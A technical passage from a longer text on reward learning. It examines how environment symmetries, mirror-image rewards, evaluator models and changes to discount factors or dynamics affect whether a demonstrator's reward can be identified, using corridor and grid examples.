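A few papers separate the symmetry condition on the dynamics from the one on the reward. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021) write them as separate equations in *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes*, but test only the one for the dynamics. *Exploiting Symmetry in Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Asymmetric Rewards* (2024) uses symmetries of the dynamics to learn more accurate models of the environment, whatever the reward. Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require the dynamics and the expert's policy to be symmetric but put no condition on the reward. Their conditions suit reward learning better because the learner can observe the expert's behaviour but not the reward.

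### When the mirror image fits the data

Suppose a reward function R explains the data. Its mirror image R* gives each step the reward that R gives the mirrored step. Three premises together imply that R* explains the data equally well:

1. The environment has the symmetry.
2. The demonstrator's decision rule is even-handed, meaning that if R would lead to some pattern of behaviour, then R* would lead to the mirror image of that pattern.
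3. The data are their own mirror image.

This result follows directly from the definitions and is not a published theorem. R predicts the data, so R* predicts the mirror image of the data, which is identical to the data. The same argument works for rotations and other symmetries.

The standard models of a demonstrator are all even-handed. A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator chooses actions according to their values, and mirroring the reward moves each value to the mirrored action. A perfect demonstrator is also even-handed if they choose evenly between equally good actions. Real people may not be even-handed. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) cites estimates that only 1% or 2% of people are ambidextrous. If a person likes both ends of the corridor equally but always turns right out of habit, someone using an even-handed model would infer that the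 right end is at least as good as the left, and possibly better.

If the data are not symmetric, an observer who can tell the cells apart can usually reject the mirror image. The demonstrator would always go right under the goal reward and always go left under (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so a single step distinguishes the two. Asymmetric data are not enough when several actions are equally good and the learner checks only whether the observed ones were among the best. For example, a recording of someone who turns right and stays in cell 5 is compatible with (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), even though turning left would be just as good under that reward.

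Sampling noise can also make a demonstrator with no preference appear to have one. A demonstrator who turns each way with equal probability will, over 20 walks, produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time, so such a split is weak evidence against the mirror image.

Symmetric data do not always add another reward function that fits, though, because R and R* can be the same function. Suppose people compare clips of equal length and their answers stay the same whenever both clips are mirrored. R* then fits too, by the argument above. But noisy comparisons determine the reward of every step that occurs in the clips up to a constant, so R* = R + c for some constant c. Mirroring both sides gives R = R* + c = R + 2c, so c must be 0 and R is its own mirror image. The same calculation applies to a per-cell reward learned from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the corridor.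 A distinct mirror image can fit only if the data fail to determine the reward for some reason other than the symmetry.

### Observers who cannot tell the sides apart

Suppose the observer watches the corridor through a camera and doesn't know whether the picture is flipped. The observer then can't tell any data from their mirror image, so the argument no longer requires the demonstrator's behaviour to be symmetric. The goal reward and its mirror image predict the same recordings, and no amount of footage from the same camera will distinguish them. If the observer guesses wrong, an agent trained on the inferred reward goes to cell 1 and gets a return of 0 instead of 9.

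This still assumes that the demonstrator stumbles equally often in both directions. If the observer knew that the demonstrator stumbles on 30% of moves to the left and 10% of moves to the right, they could infer the direction from the frequency of stumbles, even in a flipped picture.

Zweig and Bruna (2020), in *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation*, analyse a related problem in which an imitator is given a complete description of one copy of an environment, along with the policy to imitate. It then observes the expert in a second copy, where the states are labelled differently, but doesn't see the expert's actions. To act in the second copy, it has to match its states to those in the first. If the expert's transition probabilities are known exactly in both copies and have no symmetry, only the correct matching fits them. Zweig and Bruna give a condition that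 rules out such symmetry, and an algorithm that, under this condition, finds the matching in time proportional to the cube of the number of states.

The relevant symmetry is that of the environment and the expert's policy combined. An expert who always goes right breaks the corridor's symmetry, so the imitator can identify the cell where the expert stops as cell 5. A reward learner can't identify the cell this way, because it doesn't know the policy in advance.

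An expert who goes to either end with equal probability leaves two matchings that fit, and choosing the wrong one is worse than it sounds. In Zweig and Bruna's setting the actions keep their names, so an imitator with the wrong matching takes cell 4 for cell 2 and goes left there, back to cell 3. On the other side it goes right from cell 2. It wanders around the middle forever and never reaches either end, although both ends would have been fine. (The example is an elementary consequence of their definitions, not one of theirs.)

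### Four rewards for a demonstrator who goes either way

The even-handed expert is also a good test case for observers who can tell the cells apart. Abreu and colleagues call a state "neutral" if it is its own mirror image, as cell 3 is. They point out that a perfectly symmetric policy gets stuck in such states. For example, a humanoid robot cannot raise its left foot first, because symmetry would require it to raise the right one too. In cell 3 the mirror swaps the only two actions, so no deterministic policy is symmetric there, and a symmetric demonstrator has to choose at random.

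Suppose the demonstrator turns left or right from cell 3 with equal probability, continues to that end of the corridor and stays there. From any other cell, they go to the nearer end. The obvious explanation is that they like both ends equally, which gives the reward (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). Under this reward, going either way from cell 3 is worth 9, the same as going right under the goal reward.

The lopsided reward (1, 0, 0, 0.45, 0.95) explains the behaviour too. Going left is still worth 9. Going right earns 0.45 for entering cell 4 and then 0.95 at every later step, so it is worth 0.45 + 0.95 × 9 = 9. In general, a per-cell reward makes the two directions equally good if

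(reward of cell 2) + 9 × (reward of cell 1) = (reward of cell 4) + 9 × (reward of cell 5).

Taking 0.05 off the reward for cell 5 therefore pays for an extra 0.45 on cell 4.

The mirror image of the lopsided reward also fits, and so does the average of the two. To confirm this, we need the best achievable return from each cell and how much the agent loses if it takes one wrong step, toward the middle, and then acts optimally.

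| Reward for cells 1 to 5 | Best return from cells 1 to 5 | Loss from a wrong turn in cells 1, 2, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends: (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 10, 10, 9, 10, 10 | 1, 1.9, 1.9, 1 |
| Lopsided: (1, 0, 0, 0.45, 0.95) | 10, 10, 9, 9.5, 9.5 | 1, 1.9, 1.4, 0.5 |
| Mirror image: (0.95, 0.45, 0, 0, 1) | 9.5, 9.5, 9, 10, 10 | 0.5, 1.4, 1.9, 1 |
| Average: (0.975, 0.225, 0, 0.225, 0.975) | 9.75, 9.75, 9, 9.75, 9.75 | 0.75, 1.65, 1.65, 0.75 |

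All the losses are positive and the two directions from cell 3 are worth 9 in every row, so all four rewards have the same optimal actions. The data don't show that the demonstrator enjoys passing through cell 4 or that it slightly prefers the left end to the right, though an inspector who saw only the lopsided reward might report both.

The symmetry didn't create this ambiguity. All four rewards fit the earlier description of rewards that share an optimal policy, which Tian and colleagues extend to teams of agents. For a single agent, their version is

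r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a),

where V is the earlier Ψ and ζ is a penalty on actions that the policy doesn't use. The second column of the table gives V for each of the four rewards, and the third gives ζ. For example, going left from cell 5 under the lopsided reward should earn 9.5 − 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is indeed the reward for entering cell 4.

When states are labelled and the whole policy is known, all four rewards already belong to one set in Skalse and colleagues' invariance partition. Mirroring is a quick way to find other members of that set, but it can miss most of them. If we had started from (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), which is its own mirror image, mirroring would never have led us to the lopsided reward.

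A demonstrator's mistakes help an observer narrow down the possible rewards. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person with the lopsided reward takes the wrong turn about 27% of the time in cell 1 and 38% in cell 5. The person's behaviour is no longer symmetric, and the mirror-image reward swaps the two rates, so an observer can tell the two rewards apart. The rate at each end would be 27% under the both-ends reward and 32% under the average.

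### Averaging over the symmetries

It was no accident that the average of the two lopsided rewards fits. If a symmetric policy is optimal for some reward function in a symmetric environment, it is also optimal for the average of that reward function and its mirror image. The proof is again elementary:

1. Relabelling the states and actions turns an optimal policy for R into an optimal policy for R*, because the environment stays the same. The demonstrator's policy is its own mirror image, so it is optimal for both.
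2. A policy's return is a discounted sum of rewards, so its return under the average of R and R* is the average of its two returns. No other policy does better under R or under R* from any state, so none does better under the average.
3. Mirroring swaps R and R*, which leaves their average unchanged. The average is therefore invariant.

When there is more than one symmetry, we average the images of R under all of them. The formula above gives the same result directly, since averaging two rewards of that form averages their V and their ζ. In the table, each entry for the averaged reward is halfway between the entries for the lopsided reward and its mirror image.

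The result also holds for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with symmetric behaviour. R* then differs from R only by potential shaping and successor redistribution, and the average of the two differs from R by half of each.

Averaging can remove asymmetries that come only from shaping. Baroncini and colleagues prove that shaping an invariant reward keeps it invariant if and only if the potential is also invariant. If we shape the both-ends reward using the cell number as the potential, as in the earlier shaping example, the first step to the right from cell 3 earns 0.6 and the first step to the left earns −1.2. Going either way is still worth 6, because shaping subtracts 3 from every return from cell 3. Averaging this reward with its mirror image replaces the potential with its average over mirrored cells, which is 3 everywhere. This removes the apparent preference for the right and leaves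 the both-ends reward minus 0.3 on every step.

The proof shows that if any reward function explains the demonstrator's behavior, a symmetric one does too. The demonstrator's own reward may still have been asymmetric, since someone with the lopsided reward would have behaved in the same way. Preferring the symmetric explanation therefore requires an assumption about the person.

The proof also fails if the behaviour isn't symmetric. Averaging the goal reward with its mirror image gives (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). An agent with this reward has no preference between left and right in cell 3 and goes left from cell 2, whereas the demonstrator always went right. If the agent breaks the tie in cell 3 at random, its average return under the goal reward is 4.5 instead of 9.

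### Detecting symmetries in recorded data

The corridor's symmetry is obvious from a drawing, but in a larger environment one may have to search for symmetries, which is hard in the worst case. Angelotti and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Narayanamurthy and Ravindran that discovering the symmetries of a discrete decision process is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) proves a similar result for deciding whether a game has a nontrivial symmetry, even for two players with opposed interests. According to *Learning Linear Symmetries in Data Using Moment Matching* (2022), finding the linear symmetries of a probability distribution can be hard even if one knows the distribution exactly.

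Checking a symmetry that someone has already guessed is much easier. For a deterministic environment with finitely many states, Angelotti and colleagues' procedure takes a batch of recorded transitions and does the following:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from how often each next state follows each state and action, with equal probabilities for state–action pairs that never occur in the batch.
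2. Apply the supposed symmetry to every recorded transition.
3. Count the fraction of these images that have an estimated probability of 1.
4. If the fraction exceeds a chosen threshold, accept the symmetry and add the images to the batch.

For continuous states, a neural network estimates the density of recorded transitions in each region. A transition's image counts as a match if its estimated density exceeds a cutoff taken from the low end of the recorded transitions' densities.

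The procedure tends to reject a real symmetry when the batch contains only demonstrations and the demonstrator favours one side. Suppose the demonstrator always goes right from cell 3. The transitions are 3→4, 4→5 and 5→5, and their images are 3→2, 2→1 and 1→1. None of the images occurs in the batch, so the matching fraction is 0 and the procedure rejects the symmetry. If the demonstrator goes either way, the fraction is 1. An inspector should therefore run the check on transitions from varied behaviour, such as random exploration, or on the simulator's code.

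Mirroring the demonstrations can mislead the learner even when the check passes. An imagined move from cell 2 to cell 1 teaches the learner something true about the corridor, whoever made the recordings. But a mirrored demonstration that walks to cell 1 also teaches it that the demonstrator sometimes goes there, which is true only if the demonstrator's behaviour is symmetric, and the check doesn't cover behaviour.

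Mahajan and Tulabandhula instead look for symmetries in sequences of rewards. They record which sequences follow each state–action pair and treat two pairs as equivalent if they share enough sequences. In their grid world, moving east from (2, 1) and moving west from (4, 1) are mirror images when the goal is on the centre line. This method finds symmetries of the environment and the reward together, so it requires a known reward. If it were applied to a learned reward, it would show which symmetries that reward has but would not provide independent evidence about the environment.

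Their theorem guarantees that symmetric pairs come to match perfectly as the number of episodes grows, but not that matching pairs are symmetric. Under the goal reward, for instance, many different stretches of the corridor yield only zeros. Mahajan and Tulabandhula make the sequences more distinctive with potential shaping based on the distance to the goal. Baroncini and colleagues' result implies that such a potential preserves exactly the reward symmetries that leave these distances unchanged.

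### Near-symmetries and the harm a mirrored reward can do

Real environments are rarely perfectly symmetric. Abreu and colleagues give the example of someone throwing a crumpled paper into a bin with either hand, even while wearing a thick glove on the left one. The two throws can end the same way, but the muscle commands are not mirror images. A symmetry may still exist here, with a more complicated map between actions than mirroring, and their method adjusts that map while the agent trains. In other cases no exact map exists, for example if one arm is too short to reach.

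When a symmetry is only approximate, a mirrored reward can be much harder to reject than it looks, because realistic demonstrators don't optimise perfectly. Suppose the step from cell 2 to cell 1 fails one time in five, leaving the agent in cell 2, and the rest of the corridor is unchanged. Someone who is indifferent between the two directions in cell 3 could have the reward (1.025, 0, 0, 0, 1), where the extra 0.025 makes up for the delay. Under the mirror image, (1, 0, 0, 0, 1.025), going left is worth about 8.78 and going right about 9.23. A perfect optimiser with this mirrored reward would always go right, so an even split between left and right would rule it out immediately. But a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would go right only about 61% of the time, and reliably distinguishing 61% from 50% takes more than a hundred walks.

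Tests for symmetry can also miss a difference that matters. For example, a corridor of 101 cells with a barrier between cells 100 and 101 isn't symmetric, because nothing blocks the way between cells 1 and 2. But if a batch contains every action in every cell once, only 4 of the 202 mirrored transitions fail to match, so Angelotti and colleagues' procedure would accept the symmetry at any threshold below 98%. In the enlarged batch, the barrier would appear to let the agent through half the time, and a similar barrier would appear at the other end. If a demonstrator wanted to reach cell 101 but turned left because they couldn't get there, a learner using a model fitted to this data might infer that they disliked the right end. Angelotti and colleagues warn that augmenting the data can be harmful if the symmetry isn't real.

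Zweig and Bruna prove a related negative result for an imitator that has to explore the second environment itself, without an expert to watch. A near-symmetry in the dynamics can cause it to match the states wrongly, and no algorithm can avoid this problem in every such environment.

Even when the symmetry is exact, the learned reward may cause harm later if someone uses it in a different environment. In the five-cell corridor, an agent behaves the same way under all four rewards, except in how it breaks the tie in cell 3. Suppose barriers then close off both end cells. If the lopsided reward is the right one, the agent should go to cell 4 and stay there for a return of 4.5. An agent given the mirror image goes to cell 2 and gets nothing. The average makes cells 2 and 4 equally attractive, and the both-ends reward makes every policy equally good.

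The new environment in that example is still symmetric, but more often the two sides will differ in ways that the original environment didn't show. If a driver uses both lanes of an empty test track equally, a reward that slightly favours the left lane fits the driver's behaviour as well as one that slightly favours the right. On a public road in a country that drives on the right, the reward that favours the left lane would reward the car for moving into oncoming traffic.

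## Settling the ambiguity by assumption or by new data

When a lopsided reward and its mirror image both fit the data, an inspector can either assume that the demonstrator's reward is invariant, which rules out both, or collect data under new conditions where the two rewards predict different behaviour. The assumption requires no more data, but if it is wrong, the learned reward will be wrong too, possibly without any sign of the error. Collecting new data takes more work but can show whether the assumption was justified.

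### Assuming that the reward is symmetric

In the corridor, an invariant per-cell reward gives cells 1 and 5 the same value, and likewise cells 2 and 4, which leaves three numbers to learn instead of five. Of the four rewards that fit the demonstrator who goes to either end, only the both-ends reward (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the average (0.975, 0.225, 0, 0.225, 0.975) are invariant. Assuming invariance therefore rules out a preference for one side, but leaves open whether the demonstrator enjoys passing through cells 2 and 4.

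With other data, the assumption can remove all of the ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes a 2×2 grid with a movable hand and a fixed button. Each can be in any of the four cells, so there are 16 states. The agent can move the hand left, right, up or down, or press, and an episode lasts three actions. Pressing with the hand over the button earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

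A human evaluator scores the episodes while watching the grid from below, so they can see which column the hand and the button are in but not which row. They notice every press, but they notice a movement only if the hand changes column. The paper assumes that the evaluator treats every course of events that matches what they saw as equally likely, and that their score is the average return over these possibilities.

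The grid has the eight symmetries of a square: four rotations (including 0°) and four reflections. Each moves the hand and the button together, so up to symmetry there are only three situations: the hand is on the button, next to it, or diagonally across from it. The paper compares three models of the evaluator. In all three, only pressing can earn a reward.

| Model | What the evaluator distinguishes | Rewards the learner considers | Numbers to learn | Ambiguity |
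|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The three situations | Any reward for pressing in each situation | 3 | None |
| Second | All 16 states | Rewards for pressing that are equal in symmetric states | 3 | None |
| Third | All 16 states | Any reward for pressing in each state | 16 | Remains |

To see how the scores can determine three numbers, suppose that the hand and the button start in opposite corners. Three kinds of episode are enough:

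1. The hand presses three times without moving. It is diagonally across from the button, so the score is three times the reward for pressing there.
2. The hand moves into the button's column and presses twice. It must now be next to the button, so the score is twice the reward for pressing there.
3. The hand moves into the button's column, does something the evaluator can't see, and presses. The unseen action was up, down or sideways into the wall, and one of these three puts the hand on the button. The score is therefore a third of the reward for pressing on the button plus two thirds of the reward for pressing next to it.

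Under the real reward the scores are 0, 0 and 1/3, and the learner can work out from them that the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, even though the evaluator is never certain that the hand is on the button.

The first model describes an evaluator who thinks in terms of the three situations. The second can represent every combination of scores and returns that the first can, so a learner can use it without knowing how the evaluator categorises what they see. The only requirement is that the evaluator doesn't care about the orientation of the scene.

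Without that restriction, some rewards have no effect on the scores. The paper's example is a reward of +1 for pressing in one state where the hand is next to the button, and −1 for pressing in the same state flipped top to bottom. Every episode looks the same from below as its flipped version, so the evaluator always considers the two states equally likely and the two rewards cancel. Adding this pattern to the real reward, even multiplied by five, changes none of the scores. But with five times the pattern added, pressing next to the button in one of the two states would earn 5, while pressing the button earns 1, so an agent trained on this reward would deliberately miss the button whenever it could reach that state in time. The 16 states form eight such pairs, so the scores leave at least eight independent differences undetermined.

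The same paper has a simpler example of an assumption that replaces missing data. A learner wants to know what a child called Alice likes in stories. Her scores for three stories imply a value of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. None of the three stories is scary, so the scores give no information about how she values scariness. If the learner assumes that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, it can conclude that scariness has a value of 1 for Alice. It would reach the same conclusion if Alice hated scary stories, because her scores for these three would be the same.

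### Using symmetry to stretch a few demonstrations

Symmetry can also help when demonstrations are scarce. Tian and colleagues, whose assumptions concern the dynamics and the expert's behaviour, treat a rotated or reflected demonstration as a further demonstration. They first bound the error that comes from having estimated both the expert's policy and the transition probabilities. For every reward r that fits the real expert, there is a reward r̂ that fits the estimates and satisfies

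|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ · [1 if only the estimated expert takes a in s, otherwise 0] + γ Σ |V(s′) (P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a))|,

where hats mark estimates, and ζ and V are the penalty on unused actions and the value function from the earlier formula. The first term applies when the learner wrongly believes that the expert takes an action. The second grows with the error in the transition probabilities. Tian and colleagues prove that adding the transformed demonstrations never raises the worst-case bound. It helps most for steps that the original recordings lack.

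Suppose we have one recording of the demonstrator who goes to either end, and in it they go right. It contains no move to the left from cell 2, so the learner assigns all five cells the same probability of coming next. Under the both-ends reward, the bound for this move is 0.9 × (8 + 7.8) ≈ 14.2. The mirrored recording contains the move, which brings the bound down to 0. But the first bound was far above the actual error in the reward, which is only 0.18, because it adds up the sizes of errors that mostly cancel. So we can't tell from the drop in the bound how much the learned reward improved.

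The bound also applies to the whole set of rewards that fit, not to the learner's choice among them. Even with perfect estimates, that set contains both the lopsided reward and its mirror image. Mirrored demonstrations reduce the error from having too few recordings, but an unrestricted learner would still have to choose a reward from that set.

In practice, Tian and colleagues build on adversarial methods, in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agents'. Its output supplies the reward, so the agents get more reward for behaving like the expert. The researchers apply the eight symmetries of a square to both kinds of step before training the discriminator. This encourages it to give similar outputs for a step and its rotated or reflected copies, which pushes the reward toward invariance even though the theory doesn't require an invariant reward.

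They tested this on three simulated tasks with ten agents each, adding symmetry to two existing algorithms and averaging over five runs:

- **Gathering without a fixed meeting point (100 to 700 demonstrations).** The symmetric versions did better at every number of demonstrations, and matched the originals with fewer.
- **Chasing prey that moves 1.5 times as fast as its pursuers (500 to 2,000 demonstrations).** The symmetric versions again did better throughout. The originals became unstable as the number of demonstrations grew.
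- **Moving in the same direction (100 to 700 demonstrations).** The originals improved gradually but stayed well below the expert, while the symmetric versions came close to it.

In a test with physical robots, the symmetric version of one algorithm reduced the total distance travelled by 13% in the gathering task and 17% in the chase.

These results measure how well the agents behave, which is weak evidence about the reward itself. Tian and colleagues did inspect the reward for one agent, on the right of the group, at one random moment in the gathering task. With symmetry assumed, the learned reward favoured accelerating left, toward the others, and without it, accelerating right. All three tasks are also symmetric by design, because success depends on how close together or how well aligned the agents are. The experiments therefore couldn't show what happens when the assumption is false.

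### Two identical doors

Suppose an agent stands between two identical doors and is allowed to open only the left one. Opening the left door has a reward of 3, opening the right door −1, and waiting 0. The mirror symmetry that swaps the doors leaves the environment unchanged but changes the reward.

People who answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula prefer opening the left door to waiting 95% of the time, but prefer opening the right door only 27% of the time. A learner that assumes symmetry has to predict the same percentage for both. If both comparisons are equally common, the best fit is the average, 61%, which corresponds to a reward of 0.45 for either door. An agent trained on this reward always opens a door, and if it breaks ties at random, it opens the forbidden one half the time. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because no invariant reward can express the rule.

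An inspector can detect the problem by checking how well the reward fits the data. People prefer the left door to the right one 98% of the time, while an invariant reward predicts 50%. But two common practices hide the discrepancy. If the learner adds a mirrored copy of every comparison, each door is preferred equally often in the enlarged data set, so the 50% prediction fits. And if the learner only checks whether a demonstrator's actions were among the best available, always opening the left door is consistent with both doors being equally good. The check therefore requires the original data and a model that accounts for how often each choice is made. Even then, it fails if the data never show how people treat the right door, for example because it was locked during every recording.

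Including the relevant difference in the state can often avoid the problem. Suppose the forbidden door has a sign on it and the state records where the sign is. Mirroring then turns opening the right door with the sign on the right into opening the left door with the sign on the left. Both are forbidden, so the reward is invariant. In the hand and button example, the symmetries also move the button, so assuming invariance only means that the evaluator doesn't care where in the grid the button is. But nothing in the corridor's state marks the goal, so assuming invariance there means that the demonstrator likes both ends equally, which is a much stronger claim.

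### Observing behaviour at two discount factors

The alternative is to observe the demonstrator under new conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), work out what this can achieve for a maximum-entropy demonstrator, whose policy they call entropy-regularised. They first give a formula for all the rewards that lead to an observed policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

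Here λ is the weight of the randomness bonus, T gives the transition probabilities, and v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, under which π is optimal and v(s) is the best achievable total from state s. In the corridor, the reward consists of ten numbers, one for each combination of cell and action. The policy supplies only five numbers, one probability per cell, so five remain free.

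The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward λ times the log of the action's probability. This describes someone who cares only about the next step, and Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make this assumption. Under other choices of v, more of the behaviour is explained by what happens later. We can't determine from a single policy how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from the states it leads to.

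A different discount factor changes the weight of the future but not the immediate reward, so comparing the two policies can separate them. Different transition probabilities can do the same. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

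can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant, where tildes mark the second environment. Each side is a change to the reward that has no effect on behaviour in one of the environments. A change that satisfies the equation would therefore go unnoticed in both.

The corridor with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 passes this test. Comparing the equations for left and right in each cell shows that the differences between cells must be 1.8 times as large in w̃ as in w. Substituting this into the equation for either action shows that 0.8 × w(s) is the same in every cell, so w is constant.

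The ring of four cells fails the test. Its checkerboard pattern satisfies the equation with w = 1 and w̃ = 1.27 on odd cells, and w = −1 and w̃ = −1.27 on even cells. At any discount factor, the total reward from the checkerboard depends only on the starting cell, so making the demonstrator less patient does not resolve the ambiguity.

Passing the test may also not be enough in practice, because the policies are only estimates. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations may amplify errors, and suggest checking for this using the system's singular values. The corridor still passes with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, but the last step of the calculation then divides by about 0.011 instead of 0.8, so small errors in the estimated probabilities could make the result very inaccurate.

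Ending the task at random can make a person give less weight to later rewards, which we can't do by telling them to be less patient. If the corridor walk continues after each step with probability 5/9, a reward t steps away counts (0.9 × 5/9)^t = 0.5^t as much as an immediate one. This assumes that the demonstrator knows the probability and takes it into account.

### Separating the four corridor rewards

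A perfect demonstrator reveals less than a maximum-entropy one, but changing the conditions still helps. The table gives the returns for going left or right from cell 3 under the four rewards. In the last column, barriers block both end cells, so the agent goes to cell 2 or cell 4 and stays there.

| Reward for cells 1 to 5 | Discount factor 0.9: left, right | Discount factor 0.5: left, right | End cells closed, discount factor 0.9: left, right |
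|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends: (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 9, 9 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Lopsided: (1, 0, 0, 0.45, 0.95) | 9, 9 | 1, 1.40 | 0, 4.5 |
| Mirror image: (0.95, 0.45, 0, 0, 1) | 9, 9 | 1.40, 1 | 4.5, 0 |
| Average: (0.975, 0.225, 0, 0.225, 0.975) | 9, 9 | 1.20, 1.20 | 2.25, 2.25 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, someone with the lopsided reward always goes right, because the 0.45 for entering cell 4 comes immediately and the slightly lower reward at the right end matters less than before. Someone with the mirror-image reward always goes left, and the other two rewards still tie.

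If the demonstrator goes either way at both discount factors, any per-cell reward that fits must be invariant. As before, a tie at 0.9 means that the reward of cell 2 plus 9 times that of cell 1 equals the reward of cell 4 plus 9 times that of cell 5. A tie at 0.5 gives the same equation with 1 in place of 9. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that cells 1 and 5 have the same reward, so cells 2 and 4 must as well. The first remedy had to assume invariance, whereas here it follows from the demonstrator's behaviour.

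The both-ends reward and the average are both invariant, so we need another change to tell them apart. If we close the end cells, someone with the average reward goes to cell 2 or cell 4 and stays. Someone with the both-ends reward has nothing left to gain, so they are indifferent. If they move at random, they turn back from cell 4 half the time, and the chance that they stay for ten steps is about 1 in 1,000. But an indifferent person might also stay out of habit, so staying is evidence for the average reward only if we assume indifferent people act randomly.

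Closing the ends also makes mistakes more common, because it removes the large rewards that motivated the demonstrator. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the average reward and β = 1 would have only about a 56% chance of staying in cell 4 at each step. Distinguishing this from 50% takes several hundred observations.

Neither change helps an observer whose camera may have flipped the picture, because the corridor remains symmetric. That observer needs a change that breaks the symmetry, such as a barrier between cells 4 and 5 only. Someone who wants to reach cell 5 then has no reason to go anywhere in particular, while someone who wants to reach cell 1 walks to the end farther from the barrier. The barrier is visible in the picture, so the observer can tell the two goals apart even if the picture is flipped.

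### Choosing which environments to try

The corridor is small enough for a person to find a useful change by hand. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to choose environments systematically for a perfect demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state. It divides the ambiguity into two kinds. "Representational" ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, covers positive scaling, adding a constant, and the fact that a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. "Experimental" ambiguity is any other ambiguity that remains after the environments tried so far.

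In the paper's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to cell x. It may care only about x, or it may also like cell y and pass through it when this doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls shows that it does like y. A third maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which gives information about the relative size of the two rewards.

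If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, a short procedure removes the experimental ambiguity to any desired accuracy:

1. Find the best state. Put the candidates in pairs, and in each pair let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state. It settles in the better one, and since one experiment can include all the pairs, each experiment halves the number of candidates. Find the worst state in the same way.
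2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
3. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent. The state's reward is then close to α × (worst reward) + (1 − α) × (best reward).

Under the lopsided reward, cell 4 has a reward of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.5 and the agent takes it. With α = 0.75, it is worth 0.25 and the agent stays. Seven such choices narrow the reward down to within 0.01, and each experiment can test all the remaining cells at once. The whole procedure takes 13 experiments for five cells and 27 for a thousand, because the total grows logarithmically with the number of states.

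Few experimenters have such powers. Someone studying a mouse can move the walls of its maze but can't teleport the mouse. When only some environments are available, the paper proposes a greedy rule of choosing the one whose least informative outcome rules out the largest volume of the remaining rewards. An experiment never rules out more when the learner already knows more, which makes it possible to prove that the greedy rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. Calculating the volumes exactly is usually impractical, so the paper estimates them from samples.

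It tests the approach on 10 × 10 mazes, where one cell has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. With only one maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings left an average error of more than 5 in the worst-estimated cell, which is large enough to confuse the main goal with a minor one.

Cao and colleagues typically need only two environments, because a maximum-entropy demonstrator's errors reveal the relative sizes of rewards. Again, this works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed model.

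### Combining several demonstrators

The two policies can also come from two people, such as a patient one and an impatient one. Cao and colleagues' theorem covers this case if both have the same reward. If they don't, there may be no reward that fits both policies, which would alert the learner. But this check can be weak. In the corridor, two policies supply ten numbers, and a reward for each cell and action has nine that affect behaviour, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour. That leaves only one number for detecting a disagreement. If the reward depends only on the cell entered, it has four such numbers, which leaves six. A more restrictive assumption about the reward therefore makes it easier to notice that the demonstrators want different things.

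Two demonstrators in the same environment with the same discount factor are less useful. If both follow the same known model and share a reward, the second only adds more of the same data. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out reward functions that the other doesn't. But they observe that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest using several environments.

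Cao and colleagues assume that the reward for each state and action is the same in both environments. Unlike changing the discount factor, changing the dynamics can violate this assumption. In the original corridor, someone who wants to be in cell 5 gets a reward of 1 for going right from cell 4. With a barrier in the way, the same action gets 0. The person's objective hasn't changed, but their reward as a function of state and action has, so the theorem no longer applies. We could write the reward as a function of the next state instead, but this brings back successor redistribution.

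### How little may carry over to new dynamics

This matters when someone uses a reward learned in one environment in another. According to the theorem by Skalse and colleagues mentioned earlier, a redistribution that is harmless in the first environment can give any expected reward to every action whose transition probabilities differ in the second. Even a tiny difference is enough. On the slippery floor, going right from cell 4 succeeds with probability 0.8, so its expected goal reward is 0.8. Suppose the floor in the new environment is very slightly better, with a success probability of 0.81, and we want the learned reward to make the same move look terrible, with an expected reward of −5. We need a reward x for success and y for slipping such that

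0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8 and 0.81x + 0.19y = −5.

The solution is x = −115.2 and y = 464.8. No demonstration on the first floor can distinguish the resulting reward from the goal reward, but on the second floor it gives the agent a strong reason to avoid the move. A simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's creates the same risk.

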